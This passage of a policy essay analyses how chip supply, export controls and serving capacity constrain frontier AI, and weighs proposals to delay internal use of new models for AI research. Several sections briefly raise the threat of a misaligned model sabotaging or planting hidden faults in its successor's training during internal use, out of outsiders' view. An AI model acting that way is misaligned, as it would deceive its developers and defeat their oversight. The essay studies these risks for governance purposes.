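Operators would also lose flexibility. If a chip failed, its replacement would need the right permissions to join the set, and a cloud company couldn't regroup its chips as demand changed. Buyers outside China might avoid chips with such locks. A lock on American chips would also give Chinese buyers more reason to choose Huawei, which now offers a system with 384 chips in one domain.

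### How much the controls achieved

The clearest case of a delay involves training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The controls contributed by making Chinese officials want an alternative, but the immediate cause of the delay was the attempt to switch. The case also suggests that inference is easier than training to move to Chinese hardware.

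The evidence that Chinese developers delayed finished models because they lacked the hardware to serve them is much weaker. DeepSeek released V3 on cut-down chips, and Moonshot released K3 without a group of linked chips that could hold the model comfortably, unless it rented one abroad.

The controls are more likely to have raised costs and tightened capacity. Huawei's systems use several times as much power and HBM for the same job, renting abroad now carries legal risk, and a company with fewer chips has to serve more users on each one. DeepSeek's own service was slow in 2025, which is consistent with tight capacity. But running it slowly also helped keep the price low, and DeepSeek might have made the same choice with more chips.

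The controls have also helped Chinese chip makers. According to James, domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls aren't the only cause, but they gave its AI companies a reason to write software for Ascend chips. Each model that runs well on those chips makes the next American restriction on links less effective.

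HBM is the exception for now, because Chinese factories have to learn to make it in large quantities before Huawei can replace what it used to import. Yet according to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement in the November 2026 rule on data centres does not cover HBM sold separately. The older rule still accounts for most of the restriction on HBM. If Huawei's own memory works and it can produce enough, Washington will lose its strongest means of limiting how many people Chinese companies can serve.

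## Whether a limit on serving reaches internal use

Chip shortages, provider checks and export controls can all limit how many people use a new model, but they have much less effect on a developer that runs the model only for its own staff. Some of the gravest risks come from this internal use. A company can use a model to help build its successor, and a hidden fault or an act of sabotage in that work could carry over into every later model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's wishes, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. The comparison does not cover customers who misuse a model that works as intended.

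### The hardware that each use needs

Pope estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture that a rack serving 2,000 conversations generates about a thousandth as many tokens as Gemini does worldwide. A service on Gemini's scale would therefore need about 1,000 such racks.

The estimate assumes that the model fits on one rack and writes one token per pass, and it leaves out the work of reading prompts. Agents doing research also keep far more text in memory than Pope's rule allows for. With 120,000 tokens in each conversation, a GB200 rack running the 10-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples can hold about 1,000 conversations and generate 43 tokens per second for each.

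The table applies both sets of assumptions to five uses. One is a research staff of 1,000 people who each keep 20 agents busy. Another is a reinforcement learning run in which the model writes 100 trillion tokens in 60 days, half as much text as Nesov thinks developers have for pretraining.

| Use | Amount of output | Racks, by Pope's figures | Racks, with long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with 10 agents | 10 conversations | 1/200 | 1/100 |
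| A stolen copy running 100 agents | 100 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| A research staff | 20,000 conversations | 10 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 million tokens per second | 150 | 450 |
| A service on Gemini's scale | 128 million tokens per second | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Twenty racks would take up very little of a large developer's computing budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). That would rent about 31,000 GB200 racks for the quarter at Pope's $2 per chip per hour, or 12,000 at the $5.30 that SpaceX charged Anthropic in June. Twenty racks are less than 0.2% of the smaller number. They draw about 3 megawatts, too little for an outsider to notice in a company that uses hundreds of times as much. A developer could therefore give a new model to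 its researchers months before it had enough chips to sell the model widely.

By Pope's figures, a thief running 100 agents would pay about 20 times as much per token as on a full rack, because the agents would leave most of the rack's batch empty. But the rack would rent for only about $3,500 a day, and there are plenty of racks outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

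Limiting capacity is even less effective at stopping small customers. A developer confined to a single rack could serve 100 customers with 10 agents each, and one of those customers might be planning a cyberattack. In that case, customer screening and the model's safeguards protect the public. A customer who fails the screening may not have to wait long for an open-weight substitute. Open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

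### When each task takes more computing

The table counts conversations but doesn't measure how much useful work an agent does in each. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that this difference could matter a great deal. His *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if developers improve their models mainly by having them reason for longer.

Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The research staff in the table would then need 1,000 to 2,000 racks to do the same work, about as many as a service on Gemini's scale needs. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because although the thief would avoid the cost of training, using the weights as heavily as a leading company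 does would cost far more in inference than the training had.

This is the best reason to think that a shortage of serving hardware would slow internal use too, but it applies less well to a company that needs only a few answers. Ord notes that an operator can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on one hard mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. A developer with 20 racks could save its longest reasoning for its few most important research questions.

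Longer reasoning also weakens rules based on training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying pretraining by five. So a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷. The reporting threshold in President Biden's order is far above 10²⁴ and well below 10²⁷.

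Ord's other case is a company that uses the extra inference during training, where the public never sees it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used them to look many moves ahead, which produced much better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and kept repeating the cycle with the improved network.

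After 40 days and 4.9 million games, the network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

A language-model developer could try the same cycle by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeating the process with the new model. Ord doesn't know whether this would work outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If it did, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing. He says the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of such a model only once the company deploys it, and he recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current models can do.

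Ord wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Much larger models have appeared since, so developers now use both methods. Reinforcement learning and Ord's training cycle depend heavily on decode, so a developer short of suitable racks would have to run them more slowly or on a smaller model.

### How companies divide their chips

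If research used only 20 racks, no realistic shortage would affect it. Companies' accounts show that research uses far more. The table gives spending on computing. Epoch AI compiled the OpenAI figures from press reports and worked out the 2025 Anthropic figures from projections the company made near the end of that year. The latest figures come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

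| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share spent on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than $5.9 billion | Less than $3 billion | Less than a third |

The OpenAI total includes $1 billion of research computing whose cost the company spreads over several years. Downing puts Anthropic's total computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Kahn reported $9.7 billion for research and development alone, so that figure probably includes costs other than computing. Kahn's $2.4 billion for customers would be 27% of Downing's total.

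Most research computing goes into experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models account for only a small part of it.

Anthropic found that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes about 70% of all Anthropic's computing, AI-driven research takes about 8% of the total, equivalent to 1,000 to 2,600 GB200 racks at the rents used above. The 12% may include the experiments that agents run as well as the text they write. Even so, Anthropic's models already use at least 50 times as much hardware for research as the 20 racks in the first table.

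A leaked investor letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness supports the same conclusion. The fund estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. It also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take up more than 70% of the company's computing. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage with both figures. These are an investor's estimates, but the one for computing fits the filing well.

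A shortage of chips would therefore slow research as companies now do it. In mid-2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so researchers and customers were competing for the same machines. Each company decides which group gets priority, and it has a strong motive to favour research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

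A limit on public service alone could speed up research. If Anthropic stopped serving customers and moved all those chips to research, its research computing would grow by about 37%, assuming customers use 27% of the total. In practice, it could not move all of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host some of its models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a developer may have no power to reassign those machines. Anthropic would also lose revenue that helps pay for the chips. Still, a regulator that capped serving but not research would encourage a developer to devote more of its hardware to research, the riskier use.

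*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the improvements that needed more computing, the amount doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that directly limiting the computing used for research would probably not, on its own, slow such discoveries very much.

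Any fixed limit on computing would also restrict agents less over time. Worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same amount of computing could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Amodei's waiting period

A government could instead regulate what a developer does with a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

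*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a proposal whose central clause would require a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The developer could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule would cover the internal use that a limit on serving misses.

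Anthropic has begun a much shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and argues that the companies need to stop. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed a training run.

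Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain, both using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much later superintelligence would arrive. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
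|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | At least 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. The two analyses share a forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

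The wait would be hard to enforce from outside the company. A compute provider could not tell 20 racks of forbidden research from 20 racks of permitted safety testing. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, which would let them check usage logs and ask staff what the model had done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how companies divide their computing and how much research AI performs. Those figures would show a large shift towards AI-driven research, but not a small violation of the wait.

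### Patel's public release rule

Two days after Amodei's essay, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who had interviewed Pope, proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

Patel argues that a model's most dangerous use will be building its successor. He says a company that can't catch its model helping a customer make a bioweapon can't expect to catch a group of agents planting hidden faults in the next model's training data. He would still give companies time to add safeguards before a release, and the public version could refuse advanced AI research.

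He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. A release requires safety filters, legal work, secure arrangements with cloud partners, and training the model in skills that researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All of this slows a company racing to improve its own research. If each new model threatened more jobs, the company might also hold back releases to avoid the public's reaction.

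But a model can be safe for a company's own research and still be dangerous to sell, because some customers would try to defeat its safeguards and most of the company's staff would not. Patel's comparison is stronger for models that might act against their developer, because they are at least as dangerous inside the company. Ninety days without incident would also be limited evidence. AdamYedidia, who otherwise supports the rule, doubts that it would show a model was safe to use for building its successor. If the public version refused research requests, its users would never see how the model behaved when helping with research.

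For Mythos, Patel's 90-day wait from public release would have ended much later than a 90-day wait from the end of training. Anthropic was already testing the model with customers in March 2026, so a wait from the end of training would have been over by the end of June. The public first got a version, Fable 5, on 9 June, so Patel's wait would have lasted until 7 September, or until 26 September if the days when the government kept Fable offline didn't count. Patel's rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to finish Fable's safeguards sooner.

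### Serving capacity and token releases

Patel's rule could make serving capacity a limit on development. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. OpenAI could still use those models for research. Under Patel's rule it would have had to find the chips for a public release first, or continue its research with GPT-5.

The limit would be tighter or looser depending on what counts as public. The table shows what a 90-day release of the 10-trillion-parameter model would require, assuming 120,000-token conversations, one user in twenty waiting for output, and rent of $2 per chip per hour.

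| Users | GB200 racks | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $0.3 million |
| 1 million | 50 | $16 million |
| 10 million | 500 | $156 million |
| 200 million | 10,000 | $3.1 billion |

Serving 200 million people would take between a third and most of the computing that Anthropic could rent with its third-quarter budget. A model that needed 100 times as much inference for each task, as in Ord's example, would need 5,000 racks for a million users. If the law required service on that scale, the developer couldn't use such a model for research until it had built more data centres or made the model cheaper to run. Chip schedules would directly affect the pace of research, and a compute provider that held back capacity for a launch would also delay the next model. Research would continue with older models in the meantime, so the rule would only slow development.

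If the law required only that some members of the public could use the model, one rack would be enough to comply. A company could set a very high price, admit only a few thousand subscribers or allow each subscriber only a few requests a day. A company might do something similar for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, sold GPT-4.5 to developers at 30 times GPT-4o's input price and kept it in the API from February to July 2025, long enough to satisfy a 90-day rule.

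Even a very small release would have some value, because independent researchers could test the model, journalists could report on it, and governments would know roughly what the company had. But it would be less likely than a wide release to reveal faults that appear once in millions of conversations.

A regulator could demand more by tying the size of the release to the developer's own plans. During the 90 days, for example, the company might have to offer the public as many tokens from the new model as it intended to use for research over the following 90. By the investor letter's estimate, customers account for about two thirds of Claude use, so Anthropic might easily meet this condition for a popular model. It would be much harder to meet for a very expensive one. The regulator would also have to limit the price, or the company could offer tokens that nobody would buy.

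The law would also have to define when two versions count as the same model. Patel accepts Fable as the public release of Mythos because they share an underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. A company might instead release a small model trained to imitate a large one and keep the large one for research. The small model could run on ordinary eight-chip servers, and the public would learn little about what the large model could do.
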